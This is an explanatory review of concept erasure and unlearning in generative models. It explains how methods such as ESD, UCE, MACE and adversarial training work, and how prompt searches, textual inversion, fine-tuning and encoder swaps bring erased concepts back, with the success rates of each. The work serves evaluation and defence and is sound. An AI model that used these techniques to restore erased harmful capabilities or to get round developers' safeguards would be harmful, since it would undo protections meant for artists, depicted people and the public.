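# Do Concepts Erased from Generative Models Stay Erased Under Attack?

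## What does it mean for a concept to be erased?

Concept erasure means changing a trained generative model so that it no longer produces a chosen thing, such as a painter's style, a person's face, a kind of object, or a body of knowledge. The developer wants to remove only that concept and leave the rest of the model alone. For language models, this is usually called unlearning, and the target is normally knowledge or a skill.

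Suppose a developer erases cars from an image model, and the prompt "a photo of a car" now produces an empty street. The model may have lost the ability to draw a car, or it may still be able to draw one but no longer do so in response to the word "car". Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found what looks like the second case in *Unstable Unlearning*. They took a copy of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, from which an erasure method had removed automobiles and four other concepts, and trained it a little further on pictures of unrelated objects. When they then prompted it for an airplane, it produced an automobile.

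### How the models work

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means that its developers trained it to remove noise. They compress an image into a much smaller grid of numbers (the latent), add a known amount of random noise, and have the network predict that noise. The training error is ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, c, t)‖², where ε is the real noise, z_t the noisy latent at step t, c the accompanying text and θ the network's weights. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, subtracts a little, and repeats this dozens of times. A decoder then expands the result into pixels. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this method of running diffusion on compressed images, and Stable Diffusion follows its design.

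The prompt enters at every step. A text encoder turns it into a text embedding, a list of vectors with one for each word or fragment of a word. Layers called cross-attention then match the half-formed picture against those vectors. As *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) sets out, the picture's current features determine what each layer looks for, while the text alone determines what it can find. On top of this, a device called classifier-free guidance strengthens the effect of the words. The network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program exaggerates the difference:

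ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t) + α[ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ(z_t, t)], with α greater than 1.

The bracket is the pull of the word "car" on the picture, and several erasure methods work by changing it.

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) compared two similar car pictures, one made from a prompt containing the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. The contribution of the cross-attention layers depended on the word, but the self-attention layers, which relate parts of the picture to each other, contributed the features of a car either way. An edit confined to cross-attention can therefore disconnect the word from the picture while leaving the model's ability to draw wheels and windscreens mostly intact.

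Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *i1*, describe the common recipe for newer image models as a diffusion transformer trained with flow matching, where the network predicts the direction from noise to image, often with a full language model as the text encoder. Much of the evidence on image erasure, however, comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. *Beyond Prompt Attacks* (Zhu, 2026) still used it because all four method families it studied had released weights for that model.

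A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps ten thousand to a hundred thousand. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) treats the model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. The program draws one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

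Weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers in either kind of network. A large language model has roughly a billion to a trillion of them. Training takes a small batch of examples, calculates how the error would change with each weight, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this with the next batch. Nothing in this procedure makes the model store a concept in one place. As Bogen, Cooper and colleagues stress in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024), this is why nobody can find and delete a piece of information in a model the way one deletes a row from a database.

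Fine-tuning continues a finished model's training on a smaller dataset. Using a low-rank adapter, or LoRA, takes even less computation. The user keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model runs on W + BA. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that can mean training 8,000 numbers instead of a million. People share these adapters as small files. A user can add a painting style to an image model without a data centre, and may be able to restore a style that the developer removed without one too.

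### Why developers erase instead of retraining

People want to erase concepts from models for several reasons. Artists object when prompts containing their names produce passable imitations of their work, and owners of fictional characters object for similar reasons. People do not want models to produce their likeness. Developers want image models without sexual imagery and language models without biological, chemical or cyber knowledge that could help someone do serious harm. Privacy law is another reason, since researchers often interpret the European "right to be forgotten" as applying to personal data in trained models as well as databases, though Bogen and colleagues note that this interpretation is still disputed.

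One way to stop a model from generating unwanted content is to remove that content from the training data and retrain from scratch. The makers of Stable Diffusion did this for version 2.0, filtering out explicit images and retraining for 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran the same 4,703 test prompts through versions 1.4 and 2.0. A nudity detector flagged 796 images from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, so retraining on filtered data reduced the number of flagged images by less than half.

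Besides the cost, it can be hard to identify the data to remove. One person's photographs can be traced to particular files, at least in principle, but nobody can list the images from which a model learned the Impressionist style, because the style is spread over a large and unknown part of the data. Developers also often discover what they want to remove only after the model is in use.

Erasure also differs from refusal training and filtering, which can produce the same visible result. Refusal training teaches a chat model to decline certain requests. This discourages the use of a capability on common inputs, as Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, but leaves the capability intact. A filter is a separate program that checks the prompt or the output. It has to recognise whatever it blocks, so a system that filters out Spiderman probably still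 contains a good deal of information about Spiderman in a different component.

Filters can be effective as long as the developer runs the system. If a model has open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download, run and change, users run it themselves and can leave the filter out. The first Stable Diffusion included a filter for explicit images, which users found easy to disable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external safeguards of this kind trivial to switch off. Erasure appeals to developers of open models because it builds the safeguard into the weights, leaving no separate filter to remove.

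### Suppression and removal

Whether it sits there securely depends on which of the two changes has happened. Under suppression, the model no longer shows the concept when asked, but its weights still hold what is needed to produce it. Under removal, the weights no longer hold what is needed, and restoring the concept costs about as much as teaching it for the first time. (Bogen and colleagues use "removal" more narrowly, for eliminating the influence of particular training data.)

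*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) draws nearly the same distinction for image models. A method may interfere with the guidance, so that the prompt steers the image elsewhere, or it may make images of the concept unlikely whatever the prompt. The paper also explains why the empty street is such weak evidence that the model has lost the concept of cars. A diffusion model produces a coherent image even from a string of random letters, so it could produce an empty street either because it can no longer generate cars or because the prompt no longer leads it to them.

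Even if a model's outputs match those of a model that never learned a concept, the concept may not have been erased. Lee and colleagues tested this with small language models. They trained one on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the control's output probabilities, on both English and Korean text, until the two agreed almost perfectly. When they gave both models 500 steps of training on Korean, the bilingual model recovered the language far faster than the control learned it.

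The experiment is persuasive because it included a third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs. This model learned Korean at about the same pace as the control. All three models behaved alike before the attack, so the difference in pace must have come from what remained in the bilingual model's weights. The same pattern appeared when the skill was multiplication and division.

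Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, offer a reason why suppression takes so little training. They trained models on an artificial grammar with known rules, then fine-tuned them on sequences that avoided half of the rules. The models soon stopped using the deleted rules, but they still interpreted those rules correctly in context, and their internal representations barely changed until training had run for orders of magnitude more steps. The time to change behaviour grew with the inverse of the learning rate (the size of each weight update), while the time to lose the representations grew with its inverse square, as expected if random drift causes the slower change. A model trained on two natural languages and fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap. These experiments used ordinary fine-tuning rather than an unlearning algorithm,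 so they leave open how far any given unlearning method narrows the gap between changing behaviour and losing the representations.

Methods built specifically to erase knowledge usually fall short. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) found that the typical unlearned language model closes less than a third of the internal gap between the original and a model that never had the knowledge. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), concludes that most current techniques only suppress behaviour and finds none that reliably equals retraining without the data. Some developers claim no more than suppression. *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE* (2026) presents a method that leaves the weights untouched and acts only while the model runs. The paper promises "functional forgetting" and acknowledges that someone with access to the weights might still expose what they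 encode.

The never-learned control, a comparable model trained without the concept, is the natural standard for judging removal. But training involves chance, so two controls built from the same data will differ. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) therefore uses the full range of models that retraining could produce as its reference. An unlearned model can also resist relearning more than a control does. *UNO* (2025) gave unlearned image generators 50 updates of relearning and compared them with a retrained model. On handwritten digits, the unlearned models produced less of the forgotten class than the control did, but on photographs of faces, every unlearned model recovered more.

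It is also hard to define "without the concept". CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, and its data contain no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. Bogen and colleagues show that it can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because people had released their own holiday photographs under such licences and some of the photographs included him. A developer who builds a control has to decide where the concept ends, and a control whose training data excludes too few images will still learn the concept.

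### Who is attacking, and with what

Even a well-built control only shows how hard it should be to restore an erased concept. Whether an attacker succeeds depends on what they can do to the model, and four levels of access matter here.

At the lowest level, the attacker types ordinary prompts, as any customer would. Even here, results depend on the choice of prompts. Zhu tested a method that steers the image away from nudity during generation without changing the weights. The method produced flagged images 14.1% of the time on a standard set of indirect prompts, similar to those the developers had used to tune it. On explicit prompts, the rate was 85.5%, about the same as with no erasure.

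A more patient attacker, still limited to the model's interface, can use a program to optimise prompts over many queries. The program scores each output and keeps the prompt changes that bring the output closer to the erased concept. The developer can respond with rate limits and bans.

An attacker who can see the weights faces neither of those defences. The attacker can compute exactly how each number in the input affects the output, and so search far more efficiently. The input does not have to be language. In textual inversion, the attacker optimises an artificial word vector, which matches no real word, until the model produces the concept. This is still an input attack because the weights do not change.

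An attacker who can change the weights can tamper with the model by fine-tuning it, adding an adapter or altering its internal activations while it runs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do this, including people who don't intend an attack. For example, a hobbyist might fine-tune the model on harmless pictures and accidentally restore its ability to generate cars.

Any description of an attacker's access must also include a budget for queries, examples, training steps, computation and skill. Casper and colleagues observe that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that developers can only hope to make this onerous. They add that thousands of training steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a number of steps that sounds large in a paper may be small in practice. If the budget is unlimited, no model can meet the standard of "stays erased",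 including the control that never learned the concept, since anyone with enough pictures can teach it to draw a car. Almost any model that has been through an erasure method meets the standard when the budget is one plain request, so passing that test is of little use to a buyer or regulator judging the model.

Early claims often did not specify the attacker's resources. In 2023, Gandikota and colleagues wrote of their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), that "it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That is fair if the user is looking for a filter to delete. But when Suriyakumar and colleagues used ESD to erase automobiles, ships and birds and then fine-tuned the model on unrelated objects, the rate at which a classifier detected the erased objects rose from 19% to 99%. In the same test, the rate rose only from 2% to 3% for Unified Concept Editing (UCE),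 which recalculates some of the cross-attention weights by formula.

On that evidence, UCE is much safer than ESD, but Lu and colleagues found the opposite when they attacked both methods with textual inversion. Across ten objects and three painting styles, the erased concept came back in 71% of UCE's images, against 66% and 32% for two variants of ESD. The percentages can't be compared across the two studies, which used different concepts and classifiers, but the rankings can. They differ because one team changed the model's weights and the other changed only the input.

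## How is a concept erased from an image model?

An erasure method usually starts with a trained model and the name of the concept to erase. The developer chooses which weights to change and what the model should produce instead of the concept. ESD and UCE, whose ranking depended on the kind of attack, make both choices differently. ESD retrains part of the network to steer away from the concept, while UCE calculates new weights that replace it with another concept.

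### Steering away from a word: ESD

Gandikota and colleagues wanted the edited model to make an image x less likely the more strongly the original model would associate it with the concept c:

P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

Here θ* stands for the original weights, θ for the edited ones, and η for the strength of the erasure. Taking the gradient of the logarithm turns this into a statement about noise predictions, which the network can learn from. The training target is

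ε_θ(z_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(z_t, t) − η[ε_θ*(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(z_t, t)]

ESD takes the word's pull from classifier-free guidance, in the bracket, and reverses its sign.

Suppose that, for one number in the latent, the original model predicts noise of 0.5 with no prompt and 0.8 with the prompt "car", a difference of 0.3. With η = 1, the target is 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, and training adjusts the weights until the edited model predicts about 0.2 for "car". Guidance then enlarges the effect. At a guidance scale of 3, the original model would use 0.5 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.4. If the edited model still predicts 0.5 without a prompt, it would use 0.5 + 3 × (0.2 − 0.5) = −0.4, so the prompt "car" would steer the image away from cars.

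The developer needs no photographs for this. At each training step, the edited model partly generates an image from the prompt. A frozen copy of the original model then predicts the noise in that image, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program combines the two predictions into the training target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps.

Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) has two versions, which train different weights. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text prompt enters the model, and ESD-u trains the other layers. Erasing Van Gogh with ESD-x removed his style from pictures whose prompts named him and barely changed other painters' styles. ESD-u also removed features of his style from pictures in other painters' styles. "Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" therefore recommends ESD-x for named artists and ESD-u for objects and nudity, which can appear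 even when the prompt doesn't name them.

The method worked well on styles. Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely an image was to be the work of a particular artist. Genuine works averaged only 3.85 and the original model's imitations 3.21, but images from ESD-x averaged 1.12. The method worked less well on objects. Across ten objects, a classifier recognised the erased object in 12.6% of images, down from 78.2% before erasure, but it still recognised churches in 54.2%. In some of those pictures, erasure had removed the crosses but left the building. Erasing an object also lowered accuracy on the other nine, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

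Raising η makes the erasure stronger and the side effects worse. With nudity as the target, η = 1 removed 83% of flagged images and lowered accuracy on ordinary objects by 7%. At η = 10, the figures were 92% and 34%.

The same loss also works outside the original Stable Diffusion design. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) describes a version for flow-matching models that uses the predicted direction instead of the predicted noise.

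### Swapping one concept for another: UCE and MACE

Each cross-attention layer contains two matrices, W_k and W_v, that multiply the vector for a word. The first produces a key, which determines which parts of the picture respond to the word, and the second produces a value, which determines what the word contributes there. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only these matrices. To erase cars, the developer picks a replacement, such as "street", and looks for a new matrix W that treats "car" as the old one treated "street":

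min over W of Σ_E ‖W c_i − W_old c_i*‖² + Σ_P ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to erase, with c_i the word vector for "car" and c_i* the one for "street". It is small when "car" produces the output that "street" used to produce. The second sum runs over concepts that the developer wants to keep, and it is small when their outputs have not moved. Because W enters only through squared differences, a formula gives the best answer directly, with no training:

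W = (Σ_E W_old c_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old c_j c_jᵀ)(Σ_E c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

The first factor pairs each word with the output it should now produce. The second, a matrix inverse, corrects for overlap between the word vectors so that the instructions for similar words don't accumulate. In the version in *Empty SPACE* (2026), the objective has a third term that guarantees this inverse exists and also helps preserve other concepts.

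A toy example with two-number vectors and a single output shows where side effects come from. Let "car" be (1, 0), "street" (0, 1) and "truck" (0.8, 0.6), and let W_old be (10, 2). The outputs are then 10, 2 and 9.2. If the developer maps "car" to 2 and preserves "street", the solution is W = (2, 2), and "truck" drops to 2.8 even though the developer didn't mean to erase it. If the developer also preserves "truck", the best compromise is W = (4.56, 3.92), which brings "truck" back only to 6 and raises "car" to 4.56. Real word vectors have hundreds of coordinates, which makes it easier to erase some words while preserving others, but the targets for similar words still conflict.

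The calculation takes less than a minute. On the same ten objects, UCE cut recognition of the erased object to 2.6% on average and left accuracy on the others at 79.8%, both much better than ESD-u's results. It could also erase 100 artists at once with little loss of quality. At 500 artists, general image generation broke down, even with hundreds of other artists on the preservation list.

In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that methods that edit only a concept's name can miss traces of the concept elsewhere in the prompt. A text encoder mixes information between words, so in "a photo of a puppy" the vectors for the rest of the prompt also carry information about the puppy. When the team replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

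MACE therefore begins with the surrounding words. A formula much like UCE's gives each word near "airplane" the keys and values it would have had if the sentence had said "sky" instead. The developer then trains a separate LoRA adapter for each concept. The original model generates eight pictures of an airplane, a segmentation program marks where the airplane is, and training reduces that region's attention to the word. A final formula merges the adapters into a single set of weights, with less interference between them than simple averaging would cause.

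MACE concentrates its training on the later denoising steps, because the early steps set a general outline, such as a face, and the specific identity appears only after that. This makes it possible to erase one celebrity called Paul without erasing others with the same name. MACE can erase up to 100 concepts, but *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) points out that training an adapter for each one takes a lot of computation. MACE also depends on denoising, so it does not work on autoregressive image models, which produce a picture piece by piece as a language model produces text.

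### Changing the weights that draw the concept

Some methods reduce the model's ability to draw the concept. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training. To erase cars, for example, it raises the model's error in predicting the noise added to pictures of cars. This error has no natural upper limit, so the developer must decide when to stop.

*SalUn* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested ways to remove airplanes from a small diffusion model trained on ten classes of image. Gradient ascent and training on random labels also damaged the model's images of cars, birds and horses, while further training on only the other classes left it still able to generate airplanes. A model retrained without airplanes produced unrelated images when asked for an airplane and generated the other classes normally.

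Saliency unlearning, or SalUn, limits the damage by changing fewer weights. It calculates how strongly each weight affects the error on the material to forget, updates the weights with the largest effect and freezes the rest. In its developers' tests on inappropriate prompts, it blocked nearly all of the harmful images. But this measure, the gradient, identifies weights where a small change would alter the output quickly, so the frozen weights may still hold much of what the model needs to draw the concept.

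Task vectors start in the opposite direction. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, records how far each weight moved, and subtracts a multiple of that movement from the original:

θ_new = θ_0 − α(θ_tuned − θ_0)

If a weight rises from 0.40 to 0.46 during fine-tuning, then α = 2 sets it to 0.28. Choosing α is difficult. *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors* (2024) tested candidate values on the phrase "a painting in the style of Van Gogh" and on artificial word vectors optimised to produce the style. With fewer than five vectors, a small α appeared to be enough, but a newly optimised vector could still recover the style. Testing with more vectors led to a larger, safer α.

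### Building the attack into the training

*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used optimised word vectors of this kind to bring back styles that ESD had erased. Developers responded by attacking their own models during erasure.

*Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Yin, Tian and colleagues, 2025) describes the common procedure as a two-stage loop. The program first holds the weights fixed and optimises an input until the partly erased model produces the concept again. It then holds that input fixed and changes the weights to erase what the input recovered. In the next round, it searches for another input that makes the model produce the concept with the new weights.

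AdvUnlearn applies this loop to ESD. As Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, set it out, the search looks for an input c' that makes the edited model predict the same noise as the original model did for the concept's name:

c' = argmin over c of ‖ε_θ(z_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(z_t, c_e, t)‖²

where c_e is the name of the erased concept. The erasure step then uses c' where ESD would use the name. A penalty on a separate set of prompts discourages changes to everything else. According to *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025), AdvUnlearn resisted attack best when it changed the text encoder and left the image network alone.

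The search is slow because estimating the error accurately takes many noise predictions at every step. AdvUnlearn saves time by using one random sample per step. Yin and colleagues compared this with using ten samples on a half-erased model and found that the one-sample search produced images that an automatic score rated as less similar to the target concept. A developer who uses this shortcut trains against a weaker attack than a patient attacker could mount.

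RECE builds on UCE and runs a similar loop with formulas. After each edit, it calculates a word vector that the new matrices treat roughly as the old ones treated the concept's name. It then erases that vector with another edit and repeats. STEREO alternates between searching for adversarial inputs and erasing them, then adds a second stage of fine-tuning meant to protect the model's other abilities. All three methods depend on a search over text inputs, so a different kind of input may reach something the search missed.

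### New targets and new places to edit

AEGIS, from February 2026, changes what the model steers away from. Li and colleagues argue that a single word represents a concept poorly. When they erased one word with ESD, the predictions for its nearest synonym changed a lot, but those for looser synonyms hardly changed. AEGIS therefore replaces the word inside ESD's bracket with an artificial vector, optimised to lie near the centre of the whole group of meanings. To protect the model's other abilities, it pulls the weights back towards their original values, except where doing so would undo the erasure.

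The team measured the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a classifier detects the erased concept again. In their own tests on models with sexual imagery erased, one strong input attack succeeded 76% of the time against ESD and 65% against AdvUnlearn. With the new target, the rates fell to 26% and 6%.

*TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, August 2026) retrains only the text encoder. It pairs prompts that contain the concept with otherwise similar prompts that do not. A small classifier learns to distinguish the two sets from their word vectors, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The retraining takes seconds. In the team's tests, TEA resisted attacks better than the other methods tested, and it had the lowest attack success rate on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5.

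Farashah and colleagues also prove that the chance of the concept appearing in response to concept prompts is at most its chance in response to the harmless prompts, plus half of a measure of how distinguishable the two sets of vectors are. This bound applies only to prompts like those in the two sets, and only when they pass through the retrained encoder. The image network has not changed, so anyone with the open weights and the original encoder can combine them to restore the original model. The same is true of AdvUnlearn when it edits only the encoder, so both approaches suppress the concept but leave it in the image network, however well they resist prompts.

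VisualErase, from October 2026, trains on pictures. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, started from 100 images in Van Gogh's style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same scene and layout. During training, the program adds noise to the Van Gogh version and works out which noise prediction would lead the model to the realistic one:

ε_target = (z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t

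Here z_ref is the latent of the realistic picture, and α_t and σ_t are the proportions of picture and noise at step t. Since z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where z_src is the latent of the Van Gogh version, the target equals ε + (α_t/σ_t)(z_src − z_ref), which is the real noise plus a multiple of the difference between the two latents. So the model learns to remove the Van Gogh style as if it were noise.

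VisualErase trains the model to make this prediction both with the prompt and with an empty prompt, while ESD sets a target only for the prompted prediction. Xiang and colleagues also train the model to denoise the realistic pictures as the original model did, which helps preserve its other abilities.

The researchers tested the result against six attacks that use prompts or word vectors and against TINA+, which uses no text. TINA+ uses inversion, which runs the generation process backwards from a picture to find starting noise that will reproduce it. The table gives the percentage of images that a classifier recognised as Van Gogh.

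| Method | Plain prompt | Strongest of six text attacks | TINA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76 | 96 | 76 |
| ESD | 2 | 32 | 60 |
| MACE | 4 | 56 | 72 |
| RECE | 18 | 64 | 72 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0 | 44 | 68 |
| STEREO | 0 | 4 | 46 |
| VisualErase | 0 | 0 | 0 |

STEREO almost stopped the text attacks, but TINA+ still recovered the style in nearly half of the attempts. Against the other older methods, TINA+ did almost as well as on the unedited model. Some of that success may come from information in the inversion's starting picture, and testing a model that never learned the style would show how much. VisualErase had the best result here, with attack success rates of zero for the style, but these come from its developers' own tests, and none of the seven attacks changes the model's weights. The highest success rate of any attack on VisualErase was 8% for a celebrity's face and 0.1%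 for nudity.

### Avoiding a concept or destroying it

Lu and colleagues use "avoidance" for interfering with the guidance and "destruction" for making images of the concept unlikely. After destruction, the prompt still steers the model towards the concept, but the model produces something similar instead.

To tell avoidance from destruction, the team gradually strengthened each edit and watched what replaced the concept. Under gradient ascent and task vectors, the pictures tended to converge on one consistent substitute. ESD produced a wide variety of pictures, much like those the model makes with no prompt. The team associates ESD and UCE with avoidance, and gradient ascent with destruction.

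ESD's derivation starts from a formula that makes images of the concept less likely under any prompt, but its training only sets a target for the model's prediction when it is given the concept's name. A model can meet that target by changing its response to the name while keeping its ability to draw the object.

The methods that come closer to destroying a concept also did more damage to unrelated ones. A classifier recognised the requested unrelated concept in 75% of images from UCE, about 70% from either version of ESD, 60% from task vectors, 53% from STEREO and 52% from gradient ascent. The last three methods were also the most resistant when Lu and colleagues attacked the models with optimised inputs.

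Lu and colleagues suggest that making one kind of image less likely also distorts the model's estimates for similar images. Cars and buses both have wheels, windows and painted metal. The network uses many of the same weights to draw both, so a change that makes it worse at cars will probably make it worse at buses. Avoidance can leave those shared weights alone and change only how the model responds to the word "car". For styles, it is unclear how much should survive. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also affect Edvard Munch, and conclude that current methods cannot control this precisely.

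They also caution that the division is not absolute. A model edited with task vectors resisted attacks that used optimised word vectors, but it could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night* recognisably.

Avoidance can also damage the concepts most similar to the erased one. In *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Shi, Farashah and colleagues (2026) erased one dog breed, the Bluetick, and measured how often a classifier still recognised other breeds, on a scale where the original model scored 100%. The score fell to 73% for RECE, 67% for ESD-x, 57% for UCE, 48% for ESD-u and 46% for MACE. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Text Prompts* that the usual tests measure quality on everyday captions, most of which have little to do with the erased concept. These tests can therefore miss this kind of damage.

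## Can a chosen input bring an erased image concept back?

A chosen input can often bring an erased concept back. ESD and UCE change how a model responds to the word "car", but other inputs may still make it generate a car, and the developer cannot list them all in advance. In an input attack, the attacker searches for one of these inputs without changing the model's weights. The input may be a string of ordinary tokens, a word vector that matches no real word, or part of a picture.

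### Searching for a prompt

By 2024, researchers had presented three programs that search for such prompts: Prompting4Debugging, Ring-A-Bell and UnlearnDiffAtk. *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical search, similar to the one AdvUnlearn runs during erasure. The program changes a candidate prompt until the edited model's noise prediction is as close as possible to the original model's prediction for the concept's name. If the two predictions matched exactly at every step, the edited model would draw the same car as the original.

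The program can't try every prompt, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10³⁷ prompts of eight tokens. But an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate which change to each word vector would narrow the gap fastest, and then switch to real tokens near the result.

Prompting4Debugging compares the models in this way, so it needs both the original and the edited one. An outsider who already had the original would have little reason to attack the edited version, so the program is most useful to developers testing their own work. UnlearnDiffAtk also uses the edited model's weights and optimizes toward a target picture of the concept. Ring-A-Bell doesn't use the image network. It takes pairs of prompts with and without the concept, uses the difference between their text embeddings as a direction for "car", and searches for tokens that move an ordinary prompt in that direction.

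Access to the weights makes a large difference. In *TINA+*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all three programs on models from which eight methods had erased churches. On average, a classifier recognised a church in 21.5% of the images from Ring-A-Bell, 45% from Prompting4Debugging and just under 50% from UnlearnDiffAtk. Against STEREO, which includes adversarial inputs in its training, none of the three exceeded 10%.

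Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *M-ErasureBench*, also found that training against adversarial prompts helps a model resist them. They erased ten everyday classes, such as airplanes, cats and trucks, and used an object detector to check whether they reappeared. With prompts from Ring-A-Bell, the detection rate rose from 26.5% to 66.7% for ESD and from 18.5% to 36.9% for UCE. For Receler, which is trained against adversarial prompts, it stayed at about 15%. Cars were the hardest class to erase, which Weng and colleagues suggest is because cars vary so much in appearance. Even with plain prompts, ESD produced a car in 59% of images and Receler in 51%.

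### Learning a word that does not exist

A prompt search has to end on real tokens, and most possible word vectors do not belong to any. Textual inversion drops this restriction. The attacker collects pictures of cars, adds known noise to them, and has the edited model predict the noise from a prompt that contains an invented word. The program then adjusts the vector for that word to reduce the error:

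e* = argmin over e of E‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, [c, e], t)‖²

Here e is the new vector, [c, e] is an ordinary phrase with the vector inserted, and E is the average over pictures, steps and noise samples. Textual inversion reduces the same error that the developers used to train the model, but it adjusts only the few hundred numbers in e instead of the model's hundreds of millions of weights.

The technique began as a tool for personalisation. A user with a few photographs of their dog could create a word vector for it and then ask for pictures of that dog on a beach. In 2023, Pham and colleagues used the technique to attack erased models in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, and called the attack concept inversion. They recovered faces, objects and painting styles, and concluded that the erasure methods had left these concepts in the models and that other word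 vectors could still make the models generate them.

The attack was also powerful in later tests by Weng and colleagues. When they trained vectors on the edited models, the erased object returned in 91.1% of images from ESD, 90.4% from UCE and 56.0% from Receler, whose training had protected it from Ring-A-Bell. The rates fell to 41.2%, 35.7% and 12.4% when they trained the vectors on the original Stable Diffusion instead, as an attacker without access to the edited weights might do. Adding a little random noise to the reference pictures before this training raised the rates for ESD and UCE to 74.0% and 54.2%. They attribute the increase to a shift in the vector's meaning, which makes it harder for the edited model to suppress.

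A method can therefore resist prompt searches and still fail against an invented word. In the Van Gogh tests for VisualErase, Xiang and colleagues ran five prompt searches against AdvUnlearn, and none recovered the style in more than 2% of attempts, while concept inversion recovered it in 44%. Against ESD, however, UnlearnDiffAtk reached 32% and concept inversion only 8%, so a developer cannot treat the result of the attack that looks more powerful as an upper limit.

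### Seven methods under the same tests

Lu and colleagues compared several kinds of input on the same models. They used seven methods to erase 13 concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Ten were objects, including a church, a parachute, a garbage truck and a tench (a freshwater fish), and three were the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol. The team generated more than 100,000 images and used classifiers to check them for the erased concepts.

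Besides textual inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk, the researchers tried having the original model carry out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps before the edited model completed the picture. Another test added random noise after each denoising step so that the picture could drift away from the path set by the edit. This test used the original prompt and involved no optimisation. The researchers tried 24 noise settings for each prompt and kept the image that an automatic score rated closest to the concept.

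The table shows how often, in percent, the classifier recognised the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often it recognised a concept the developer wanted to keep.

| Method | Plain prompt | UnlearnDiffAtk | Textual inversion | Completion after 5 steps | Completion after 10 steps | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
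| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods appear successful on plain prompts. Attacks reveal differences between them, but the ranking can change with the attack. RECE was close to gradient ascent under UnlearnDiffAtk, at about 7%, but much closer to UCE under textual inversion. For the model edited with task vectors, adding noise worked slightly better than either optimised attack. STEREO held textual inversion to 6.3%, but produced the erased concept in 21.2% of images when it took over generation after ten steps.

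The low scores of STEREO and gradient ascent are hard to interpret because both methods also damaged unrelated concepts, and a model that draws badly in general will produce fewer churches under any attack. Even a model that produced only static would get the best possible score, zero, in every column except the last.

Running the same tests on concepts the developer meant to keep would help separate erasure from damage to the model. For example, the original model could start an image of a parachute, which would then be passed to a STEREO model with churches erased. If the STEREO model could complete the parachute but not a church, the low score for churches would be evidence of erasure. If it could complete neither, the score would mostly reflect damage.

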